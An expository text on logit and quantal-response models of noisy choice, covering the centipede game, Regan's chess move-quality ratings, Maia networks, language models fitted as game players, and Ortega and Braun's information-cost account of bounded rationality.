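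This $\beta$ has no units, so it would carry over perfectly if people judged payoffs by their ratios. But the power rule, like the simple proportional rule it generalises, needs positive payoffs and a fixed zero point. Goeree and colleagues report that power rules have fitted better than logit in experiments where the stakes ranged from a few dollars to several hundred.

The centipede game illustrates the difference. Two players take turns to either take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the amounts. In a four-move experiment that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1992, the rate of taking rose from 7% at the first move to 75% at the last, where the player could take 320 cents or pass and receive 160. Under the logit rule with a fixed $\beta$, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ would, so players late in the game should almost always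 choose the option that pays them more. Yet a quarter of players at the last move passed, giving up 160 cents. Some of them may have been generous, since passing also raised the other player's payoff from 80 cents to 640.

Goeree and colleagues fitted the power rule to this game and a six-move version together, using a single $\beta$ of 1.16. The fitted rule predicts that players take 69% of the time at the last move of both games. The observed rates were 75% in this game and 85% in the longer one, even though the stakes at the end of the longer game were four times as high. The rule is less accurate in the middle of the longer game, where it predicts that players take 27% of the time at the fourth move and they took 53% of the time.

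## Chess players rated by the quality of their moves

In laboratory games, researchers don't know what the payoffs are worth to the players and have no separate measure of the players' skill. In chess, programs called engines play far better than any human and can assign a value to every legal move, so researchers don't have to infer utilities from the player's own choices. Elo ratings measure a player's strength from game results alone. Researchers can therefore fit a choice rule to the moves and check the fitted parameters against the ratings.

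Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has built such a model with several colleagues and uses it to judge allegations of cheating for FIDE, the World Chess Federation. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent expects to score about 75%. Regular club players are rated 1200 to 1800, masters start at 2200, grandmasters at about 2500, and world champions are around 2800.

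### From evaluations to move probabilities

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3, run to a fixed search depth, to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position. Engines express values in pawns, so a move worth +0.48 leaves the player about half a pawn ahead. These values are the only information about the position that the model uses.

Write $v_0$ for the value of the best move and $v_i$ for the value of another move. The model first turns the gap between them into a scaled gap $\delta_i$, which is smaller when one side is already well ahead. It then gives each move a probability that is a power of the best move's probability $p_0$. In the compact form given by Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*:

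$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, which determines $p_0$ and hence all the others.

The parameter $s$, for sensitivity, is measured in pawns. A smaller $s$ makes small differences in value count for more, so a perceptive player has a low $s$, despite the parameter's name. The parameter $c$, for consistency, controls how quickly the probability falls as the gap grows beyond $s$. A player with a high $c$ rarely makes big mistakes.

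Suppose a player has three candidate moves. The best keeps the game level at 0.00, the second leads to −0.10 and the third to −0.60. The scaled gaps are 0, ln 1.1 = 0.095 and ln 1.6 = 0.470. Regan and Haworth's fit gives $s = 0.080$ and $c = 0.513$ for players rated 2700, and $s = 0.168$ and $c = 0.436$ for players rated 1600. With the 2700 values, the exponents are 1, 2.99 and 11.9. Solving $p_0 + p_0^{2.99} + p_0^{11.9} = 1$ gives the probability of the best move, $p_0 = 0.678$.

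| | Best move (0.00) | Second (−0.10) | Third (−0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo 2700 | 67.8% | 31.3% | 1.0% |
| Elo 1600 | 59.5% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

The two players choose the slightly inferior move about equally often. Most of the difference in skill is in how often they make the serious mistake.

### Why the plain logit rule fails here

A gap in value subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of a move's probability under the logit rule, but multiplies that logarithm by a fixed factor under Regan's rule. A logit chooser with a $\beta$ of about 5.4 per scaled pawn also picks the best of the three moves 59.5% of the time, but makes the serious mistake 5% of the time, compared with 8% under Regan's rule.

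Regan didn't expect the logit rule to fail, because other sciences use it widely. In *London Calling* (2018), he tested three rules on 10,289 positions from an 1883 tournament in London. He fitted each rule to match how often the players chose the engine's top move. The "logit with exponent" rule raises the gap to a fitted power before applying the logit formula, so it has two parameters, like Regan's own rule.

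| Move chosen | Actual | Plain logit | Logit with exponent | Regan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Second-best | 16.9% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| Third-best | 9.3% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Tenth-best | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The plain logit rule also predicted that players would lose an average of 0.145 pawns per move, but they lost 0.270. Adding the exponent corrected this prediction but made the one for the second-best move worse. The comparison with Regan's rule isn't perfectly controlled, because the logit runs used raw gaps and the run of his rule used scaled ones. However, Regan reports that no change to the utility function or the fitting method fixed the logit rule's predictions. His own rule predicts too many large errors, with twice as many of four pawns or more as the players made (0.67% against 0.34%).

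Regan's rule violates Luce's axiom because the odds between two moves depend on which other moves are available. If only the first two moves of the example were available, a 1600 player would choose the better one with odds of 1.7 to 1. If there were eleven moves worth −0.10 alongside the best one, the odds of the best move over each of them would be 4.4 to 1, and the player would choose it 29% of the time. The logit rule would keep the odds at 1.7 to 1, so the player would choose the best move only about 13% of the time. The good fit in chess is therefore evidence that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not that they follow the exponential formula. Regan has not derived the double logarithm from anything more basic.

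### Fitted parameters and Elo ratings

Regan and Haworth collected tournament games in which both players had ratings within about 10 points of 1600, 1700 and so on up to 2700. Each set contained between 5,000 and just over 25,000 positions. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

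| Elo | s | c | Chose the engine's first choice | Average scaled loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The closest counterpart of $\beta$ is $1/s$, which doubles from about 6 per pawn at a rating of 1600 to 12.5 at 2700. It increases with rating except at 1800 and 1900. This ordering is partly a result of smoothing. When $s$ and $c$ are both fitted freely, a change in one can offset a change in the other, so Regan and Haworth replaced the fitted values of $c$ with a straight line and then fitted $s$ again.

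The parameters are also similar for different groups of players with the same rating. For players rated 2600, $s$ was 0.087 in both 1976–1979 and 1991–1994, and 0.089 in 2006–2009. It varied much less across these periods than $\beta$ did across payoffs in matching pennies. This stability led Regan and Haworth to conclude that Elo ratings had inflated little or not at all.

To rate a player, Regan and Biswas fit $s$ and $c$ to the player's moves, then calculate how much a player with those parameters would be expected to lose per move on a fixed set of positions from world championship events. The rating is 3475 minus 13,896 times this expected loss, measured in pawns, so losing an extra hundredth of a pawn per move lowers the rating by about 139 Elo points. Because some players face harder positions than others, using the same set for everyone makes the ratings easier to compare.

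The formula for inferring ratings from moves was trained on tournament games between players rated 2200 to 2700 and tested on the 17 world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, most of which were of a higher standard. The inferred ratings averaged 2739, and the official ratings averaged 2741. For 30 of the 34 individual performances, the official rating was within two standard deviations of the estimate. The other four were outside that range by at most seven points.

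But those ranges are wide. Bobby Fischer's 680 moves in 1972 gave an estimate of 2751, with a range of 2584 to 2919. Vladimir Kramnik's 274 moves in 2008 gave 2534, with a range of 2246 to 2821, when his official rating was 2772. The official ratings of all the players in these matches ran only from 2655 to 2849, so the test shows that the model gets the general level right but is weak evidence of whether it can rank champions. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) puts Sergey Karjakin at 2890 ± 125 and Magnus Carlsen at 2835 ± 135 in their 2016 match, although Carlsen's official rating was 81 points higher than Karjakin's.

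Pooling all 21,397 championship moves narrows the range to about 28 points either way. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses far fewer moves per player. It identifies a player's skill group from the first 16 half-moves with at most 31.7% accuracy, using statistics of common move sequences instead of engine values. But moves accumulate faster than results, since a professional might play 50 games a year and make 1,500 informative moves in them. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) combines the two by including each move's quality in the Elo update.

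### Larger errors in lopsided positions

Players lose more value per move when either side is ahead. Regan's 2016 analysis of 2.9 million positions found that grandmasters rated 2600 lose an average of 0.06 pawns per move in level positions but 0.12 when they are 0.75 pawns ahead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found the same pattern with four different engines. In games between computers the effect was much weaker, and it almost vanished for the side that was ahead.

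One explanation for the extra errors when one side is well ahead is that people perceive differences in value relative to the size of the advantage, much as shoppers care less about a small saving on an expensive item. Another is that the errors are rational, because players want to win the game and a pawn matters less when the game is nearly decided. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to human games, going from one pawn ahead to level lowers expected score by about 18 percentage points, while going from three pawns ahead to two lowers it by about 9.

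Regan and colleagues used rating differences to test whether perception or rational risk-taking better explains why the size of players' errors varies with the evaluation. A 150-point rating advantage offsets a disadvantage of more than a pawn, as measured by Stockfish. If players were more careful when the outcome was most in doubt, the stronger player should make the smallest errors when about a pawn behind. Instead, errors were smallest at an evaluation of zero, whether the opponent was stronger or weaker. This favours perception, though Regan and colleagues call it only a partial test.

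The scaled gap $\delta$ corrects for the effect under either explanation. Regan and Haworth chose the factor $1/(1+|z|)$ because it made the average error roughly the same at every evaluation. A slip of 0.6 pawns has a scaled size of 0.47 when the position is level but only 0.22 when the player is two pawns ahead. If all three moves in the earlier example were worth two pawns more, the 2700 player would make the serious mistake about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

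A close fit doesn't show that the scale is right. In the 2016 data, a straight line relates average error to Elo with an $R^2$ above 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect fit) even without rescaling. Extending that line to zero error gives perfect play a rating of at most 3200, below the published ratings of the engines that did the analysis. With rescaling, the line fits slightly better and the rating for perfect play rises to nearly 3400.

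### Dependence on the engine and the rating system

Engine analysis is reliable only for players weaker than the engine. Regan's seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025) estimate that the analysis can distinguish skill levels up to about 3100 Elo, beyond which it reaches "a horizon of noise". At the search depths Regan uses, two leading engines agree on the best move in only about three positions out of four, so a player who disagrees with the engine may be right.

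The size of the pawn unit also varies between engines. Regan and colleagues found that the Stockfish versions of the time gave values about 1.5 times as large as most other engines did. Switching to such an engine would raise $s$ by a similar factor, even if the players stayed the same.

An engine's evaluation of a position also doesn't exactly match the position's value to a human. At the same evaluation, human players score 2 to 3 percentage points less when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Regan and colleagues found no such difference in games between computers.

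The Elo scale also needed checking. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) reports that Regan and Haworth found a linear relation between Elo and both the average loss and the share of first-choice moves. Another set of University at Buffalo notes, with more data on weaker players, shows a kink in this relation near 2000. The FIDE statistician Jeff Sonas had separately found problems with the lower ratings and proposed compressing the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000. His correction made the relation almost exactly linear, and FIDE adopted it in March 2024. By then, move quality was a reliable enough measure to support correcting Elo ratings, which had originally been used to validate it.

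### Models that look at the board

Regan's rule always makes the engine's first choice the most likely move, so it can't represent a bad move that tempts most players. Regan and Biswas themselves doubt the assumption that improving a move never makes it less popular, because chess players say that "weaker players prefer weaker moves".

Neural networks trained on human games can learn which bad moves are tempting. The Maia models predict a player's move from the board and the players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest, Maia-3, predicts the exact move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast online games, compared with 55.9% for the earlier model Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Under Regan's rule, the best single guess is always the engine's first choice, which players chose 43% of the time at a rating of 1600 and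 56% at 2700, though those were slow tournament games. Maia-3 also predicts substantially better when it has the previous seven positions as well as the current one, whereas Regan's model treats each move as an independent decision.

Players of equal strength also differ from one another. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one person's games improves its predictions for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, but takes at least 5,000 games.

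Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move is a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the engine's best move at higher ones. No rule that always favours better moves can make those blunders the most likely choice, whatever its $\beta$. To test whether the network loses chess knowledge at low settings, they used simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the final layer, separately for each concept, raised the share of best moves at the lowest setting from 14% to 83%.

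So Maia-2 imitates weak players by changing how it uses the information it encodes. This resembles the logit rule, in which an agent has access to the values but acts on them imperfectly. But the retrained layers lost much of their advantage on positions that involved other concepts, which is hard to explain with a single level of noise. The finding also concerns a network's imitation of beginners, and human beginners may not know the concepts.

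## Language models fitted as players of games

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is chosen by the logit rule. The model computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for every token $j$ that could come next. The software then draws a token with probability proportional to $e^{z_j/t}$, where $t$ is a setting called the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score.

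Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. Variation in the answers then can't come from differences in taste between people, which is one of the alternative explanations for a low $\beta$ in human data. This helps in estimating $\beta$, although the estimates still depend heavily on the researcher's own choices.

### Sampling temperature

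Suppose that a model answers with a single token, and that the scores of the possible answers rise in a straight line with their utilities, with slope $a$. The probability of each answer is then proportional to $e^{(a/t)\,u}$, so

$$\beta = \frac{a}{t}$$

The slope $a$ describes how strongly the model's scores favour better options, while the experimenter chooses the temperature $t$. Only the ratio $\beta = a/t$ can be estimated from the model's answers. A model with a slope of 2 at temperature 0.5 and a model with a slope of 4 at temperature 1 both have a $\beta$ of 4, and nobody could distinguish them without access to their scores.

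Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, measured how $\beta$ changes with temperature in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In their puzzle, someone picks one of two boxes with known odds and draws a ball from it. The model knows the colour of the ball and how many red and blue balls each box holds, and has to say which box it was. It answered 400 versions of the puzzle, 20 times each, at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1. Bayes' theorem gives the probability $p$ that the left box is correct. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the logit rule predicts

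$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(2p-1)}}$$

The fitted $\beta$ was infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. When one box is 60% likely to be correct, the fitted curves give the model a 99.5% chance of choosing it at temperature 0.5 and a 97% chance at temperature 1.

According to the formula $\beta = a/t$, halving the temperature should double $\beta$, but the estimate rose only by half. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a doubling, since their standard errors are 30 to 40% of their size. The formula also might not hold here, because the model was prompted to write out its calculation before answering, so the temperature affected every token of the calculation as well as the final letter.

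A low temperature makes answers consistent, whether or not they are correct. On a question about mixing alloys, GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong answer in 19 of 20 runs at temperature 0, but gave the right one in 4 of 20 at temperature 1. Across 500 maths questions, single answers were slightly more accurate at temperature 0. When Huang and colleagues took the most common of three or five answers, higher temperatures were more accurate.

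Temperature accounts for only part of the noise in a model's choices. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had models choose between teams and estimated how large the difference in value must be before a model reliably prefers the better team. This threshold was 0.15 at temperature 0 and 0.24 at temperature 1, which they roughly convert to $\beta$ values of 6.7 and 4.2. The errors at temperature 0 are presumably consistent misjudgements, which the logit rule wrongly treats as random.

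### The unit of payoff

The appendix of the two-box study lists a $\beta$ of 26.49 at temperature 0.5 and 17.86 at temperature 1, twice the values in its main text, probably because of the factor of 2 in the formula above. Multiplying all the payoffs by $s$ divides the fitted $\beta$ by $s$, so the larger values describe the same choices if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, which halves the gap between their payoffs.

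When payoffs are small, an agent with a large $\beta$ can still often pick the worse option. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which users choose between companies that run language models. The users follow the logit rule with a $\beta$ of 1,000, with utility measured in dollars. An answer is worth only 0.5 to 0.7 cents to a user after subtracting its price. If one of two companies is better by a tenth of a cent, a user picks it just 73% of the time. If utility is measured in units of half a cent instead, the same users have a $\beta$ of 5.

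The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose experiments with people gave $\beta$ estimates of 4 to 16 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. If the whole scale is worth half a cent, measuring utility in dollars gives a $\beta$ of 800 to 3,200 for the same behaviour.

Whether multiplying every payoff in the prompt changes a model's choices is a separate, empirical question, as it was for the students who played matching pennies.

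### Depth of reasoning

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability from the influence of the game. They tested 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 13 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff, but only if the other player also cooperates. Each model played each game 30 times at temperature 1, making a single move each time.

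They fitted a truncated quantal response equilibrium, which combines the logit rule with the cognitive hierarchy model. Players at level 0 choose at random. A player at level $k$ expects opponents to be at lower levels and responds by the logit rule with

$$\beta_k = \gamma k$$

so players who reason more deeply also choose more precisely. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, in which a share $e^{-\tau}\tau^k/k!$ of players is at level $k$. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\gamma$, so $\tau$ has no units. Jia and colleagues interpret $\tau$ as reasoning ability and $\gamma$ as the effect of context. They estimate both separately for each game, and rank the models by $\tau$.

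OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest $\tau$, alone or tied, in seven of the 13 games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. Jia and colleagues infer that size alone does not determine strategic reasoning. In the basic mixed-motive game, the top score was 3.90, for a Granite model with 3 billion parameters, while LLaMA-3.1 with 405 billion scored 1.37. They also found that telling a model to reason step by step does not always help. In the basic competitive game, it raised the $\tau$ of Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered that of GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51. In the one game with human data, 17 model set-ups scored above the human participants.

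A model's $\tau$ can vary widely across games, which suggests that $\tau$ does not measure ability separately from context. Scores for o1 ranged from 0.07 to 4.74. Another Granite model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.003 in the high-stakes version of the competitive game and 3.43 in the low-stakes version.

Many of the games provide too little information to estimate both $\tau$ and $\gamma$. In a symmetric game with two options, the data consist of one number, the share of runs in which the model chose the better option. Suppose a model chooses it in 24 of 30 runs. If $\gamma$ is very large, only level-0 players make mistakes, and they do so half the time. The share of level-0 players must then be 40%, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.916. If $\gamma$ is smaller, players at higher levels make mistakes too, and the same 24 runs imply a higher $\tau$. The value 0.916 appears three times in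 the results for the cooperation games, which suggests that the fitting procedure often settled on a very large $\gamma$, in which case $\tau$ is just another way of expressing how often the model chose the better option.

The ties at the top have a similar explanation. Six models share a $\tau$ of 4.225 in one of the games. A model that never makes a mistake should have an infinite $\tau$, because any finite value leaves some players at level 0. But a computer has to stop adding up levels somewhere. If it stops at level 10 without rescaling the shares to add up to one, the best fit for a perfect record in a two-option game is

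$$\tau = \left(\frac{10!}{2}\right)^{1/10} \approx 4.225$$

This score probably means that the model made no mistakes in 30 runs, and it doesn't indicate how many steps ahead the model reasoned.

### An audit of fitted values

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their own study in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. The first version had presented QRE as a measure of strategic sophistication. They used data from 1,855 interactions among seven models and estimated $\beta$ in two of the games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a bluffing game. In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have a number at least that high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points, but a player caught bluffing loses 4.

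The experiment limited every reply to 1,024 tokens. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software silently recorded a default move. This happened in 99.5% of the bluffing rounds played by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in 78% of its prisoner's dilemma rounds, where the default was to defect. The first version of the paper reported a $\beta$ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma and described its defections as well timed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both findings because the results reflected the software's default move.

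These are the corrected estimates for the five models with enough real answers in both games. The last column covers rounds in which the secret number was 1, 2 or 3.

| Model | β, bluffing game (95% interval) | β, prisoner's dilemma | Share of bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 0 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 0 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 0 | 71% |
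| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 0 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 0 | 73% |

The models cooperated in at least 85% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 99.5%, so a fitted $\beta$ of 0 does not mean that they chose at random. The formula used to assign utilities gives defection the higher utility in most rounds, so the models kept choosing the option with the lower assigned utility. Since $\beta$ can't be negative, the logit rule fits this behaviour best at 0, where it gives both options equal probability. The models' cooperation may have been sensible, because they did not know when the game would end.

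The formula for the bluffing game is wrong in another way. It was left over from the first version and awards points equal to the number claimed, which the actual game did not do. It also assumes a fixed rule for how players update their expectations about being challenged. The fitted $\beta$ measures how closely a model's claims follow this formula. GPT-4o-mini has the highest value, yet it bluffed in only 11% of the rounds in which it had a low number, compared with two thirds in the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed for the actual game.

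They also tested whether the logit model could predict decisions in games it had not been fitted to, specifically whether a language model would bluff in each round with a low number. Assuming only that each language model bluffs at a fixed rate gave better predictions for all five. For GPT-4o-mini, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual decisions was 70% with the fixed rate and 50%, equal to chance, with the logit model. GPT-4o-mini's fitted $\beta$ was close to 0 in this test, but 1.11 when the analysis covered all secret numbers and every possible claim. Much as with duplicated options, the estimate depends on how the analyst defines the choice.

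Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the bluffing game but kept the payoffs and temperature the same. GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing with low numbers rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at about 59%. Only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and the new ones displayed the permitted claims more prominently, so it's unclear which change mattered. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that a fitted $\beta$ summarises a model together with the payoffs, and is not a structural rationality parameter.

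### Which comparisons remain valid

Two models can be compared if they play the same game with the same payoffs, prompt and decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum reply length), and if the analyst uses the same list of options and utility formula for both. The unit of utility then cancels out of the ratio of their $\beta$ values. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's $\beta$ is 2.1 times Claude Haiku's on any payoff scale. Both models ran at temperature 1, so the temperature also cancels if the two companies' software treats that setting the same way.

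The comparison supports the claim that GPT-4o-mini's choices follow the utility formula more closely. This would show that it plays better only if the formula matched the real payoffs and the logit model predicted the choices well, and neither was true in this study.

Comparing a model with itself after changing one thing, such as the temperature, is also reasonable if there is enough data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried this with Claude Haiku at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1. Its bluffing rate varied between 50% and 65% without a clear trend, but they had only ten games per temperature.

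Comparisons between games are harder to justify. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report $\beta$ multiplied by the average difference in utility between the best and worst options, which gives 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.77 for Claude Haiku in the bluffing game. This product has no unit, but it still depends on the temperature, the prompt and the utility formula, and it remains 0 for every model in the prisoner's dilemma. The first version of their study compared the models' $\beta$ with human estimates, but the corrected version drops that comparison.

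## Timed puzzles and the parameter as a price on information processing

A fitted $\beta$ would be easier to compare across tasks if it corresponded to something researchers could measure separately, such as thinking time or computation. One derivation of the Gibbs distribution seems to offer such a link. It assumes that an agent incurs a penalty for moving its choices away from the default distribution, and $1/\beta$ is the weight on that penalty.

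### Maximising utility minus an information cost

In 2011, Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, proposed that an agent with limited resources chooses the probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$F(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is average utility. The second subtracts $1/\beta$ units of utility for each nat of the agent's KL divergence from the default $q$.

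The maximum takes only a few lines to find. Write $p^*$ for the Gibbs distribution, $p^*(x) = q(x)\,e^{\beta u(x)}/Z(\beta)$. Taking logarithms and solving for utility gives

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)} + \log Z(\beta)\right]$$

Substituting this into $F$ makes $q$ cancel:

$$F(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs distribution is the unique best choice. The value of the decision to the agent, minus the penalty for information processing, is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$.

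For options worth 0, 1 and 2 with a uniform default, the values are:

| β | Price per nat | Average utility | Information cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| infinite | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $Z(\beta)$ approaches 1 plus $\beta$ times the default average, so the value approaches the default average. When $\beta$ is very large, the best option dominates $Z(\beta)$, and the value approaches that option's utility. When $\beta$ rises from 1 to 3, the price of information falls to a third, but the agent's total cost rises slightly because it processes more than three times as much information.

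### The axioms behind the cost

The KL divergence needs a justification because many other penalties would also keep an agent near its default. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives it from three assumptions about the cost of bringing about an event. The cost depends only on the event's probability given the current situation, less probable events cost more, and reaching an event in two steps costs the same as reaching it in one. Because probabilities multiply over successive steps while costs add, the cost must be $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$. For example, singling out one of eight equally likely options costs three times as much as singling out one of two.

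Effort probably does not depend only on probability. Finding a given name in an alphabetical phone book is much easier than finding a given number in it, even if both have the same chance of turning up on a random line. Similarly, in Ortega and Braun's physical analogy, forcing a two-state device into one state fixes the same number of bits whether the device is a gas molecule in a box, a coin, a door or a train facing north or south, but the energy per bit differs between them. The axioms allow $\beta$ to account for these differences, so its value depends on the device.

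The additivity assumption is also questionable if the cost is time. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, illustrate the cost with an agent that draws options at random until it hits a target. If the target has probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ draws on average. Finding a one-in-a-thousand group and then a one-in-a-thousand member of it takes about 2,000 draws if the agent can confine its later draws to the group, but finding the same member directly takes about a million. Only the logarithm of the number of draws is additive, and the paper defines the cost as proportional to it. If every draw takes a second, a 10-bit search lasts about 17 minutes and a 20-bit search about 12 days.

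The axioms also do not give $F$ on their own. They imply that the total cost of a decision equals the average of a separate cost for each option, plus $\frac{1}{\beta}$ times the KL divergence. To get $F$, Ortega and colleagues define an option's utility as a constant minus its cost. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, replaces the option costs with arbitrary numbers and calls the KL term an "unavoidable" tax on every choice. But if utility comes from somewhere else, such as money or points in a game, the axioms do not show that an agent should trade it against KL divergence at a constant rate, so this has to be assumed separately.

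Maximising $F$ also looks harder than picking the best option, so an agent would not seem to save effort by doing it. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent does not maximise $F$. It searches until its resources run out, and an observer can describe the results as if the agent had made the trade-off. This reply works only if the search process produces the Gibbs distribution.

### Counting draws

Ortega and colleagues supply one, known as rejection sampling. The agent draws an option from the default distribution and accepts it with probability

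$$e^{\beta\,(u(x) - T)}$$

where $T$ is a target at least as high as the highest utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting $x$ on a given try is $q(x)\,e^{\beta(u(x)-T)}$, which is proportional to the Gibbs probability. Adding up these chances gives $Z(\beta)/e^{\beta T}$, so the expected number of draws is

$$\frac{e^{\beta T}}{Z(\beta)}$$

With options worth 0, 1 and 2 and a target of 2, an agent with $\beta = 1$ accepts the options with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and needs 2.0 draws on average. At $\beta = 3$ the probabilities are 0.002, 0.05 and 1, and the average is 2.9 draws. An agent with $\beta = 0$ accepts whatever it draws first, and one with infinite $\beta$ accepts only the best option, which takes three draws on average.

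This gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning as the agent's pickiness, but the number of draws also depends on other things, such as the agent's target. Suppose the agent doesn't know that the best option is worth 2 and sets its target at 3. Its choices keep the same distribution, but it now needs 5.4 draws on average at $\beta = 1$ and 57 at $\beta = 3$.

The number of draws also depends on how rare good options are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. By the formula above, with a target of 1, an agent needs about 19 draws at $\beta = 10$ and 99 at $\beta = 50$, and the total number of options hardly matters. If instead one option in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, an agent with $\beta = 10$ makes about 21,600 draws on average and still chooses a worthless option 98% of the time.

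The procedure works only if utility has an upper bound. Without one, some options have utility above any target, and the formula gives them an acceptance "probability" greater than 1. An agent that accepts all of these options no longer favours the best among them, so its choices don't follow the Gibbs distribution.

Another simple search is to make $m$ draws and keep the best. Ortega and Braun prove that, for a finite set of options, the choice probabilities from this search become exponentially close to those of a Gibbs distribution with $\beta = m$ as $m$ grows, and they therefore liken $\beta$ to a number of samples. But both distributions concentrate on the best option as $m$ grows, so they must converge eventually. For smaller $m$ the match can be poor. Three draws from the three-option example include the best option 70% of the time, while the logit rule with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95%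 of the time.

Keeping the best of $m$ draws gives exactly the Gibbs distribution with $\beta = m - 1$ if options vary continuously and utility is the logarithm of the share of options that are no better. On any other utility scale, $\beta$ is not a count of draws.

### Puzzles under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the theory by varying a measurable resource, time. They recruited 30 people online to solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and people had to set three central circles to black or white so that every patch matched at least one of them in both colour and position. Each puzzle was a logic problem in visual form, and exactly one of the eight possible settings solved it.

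After 90 training trials of ten seconds, each person did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know a trial's length in advance, although a signal appeared one second before the end, and they could change their answer until then. People had trained on four of the five puzzles. One of these four made up 9 of every 19 test trials, so someone with no time to look would do best by always giving its answer. The fifth puzzle was this common one with its colours swapped, and it came up once in every 19 test trials.

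Ortega and Stocker modelled the probability of answer $y$ to puzzle $x$ with time limit $t$ as

$$p(y \mid x, t) \;\propto\; q(y)\,e^{\beta(t)\,u_x(y)}$$

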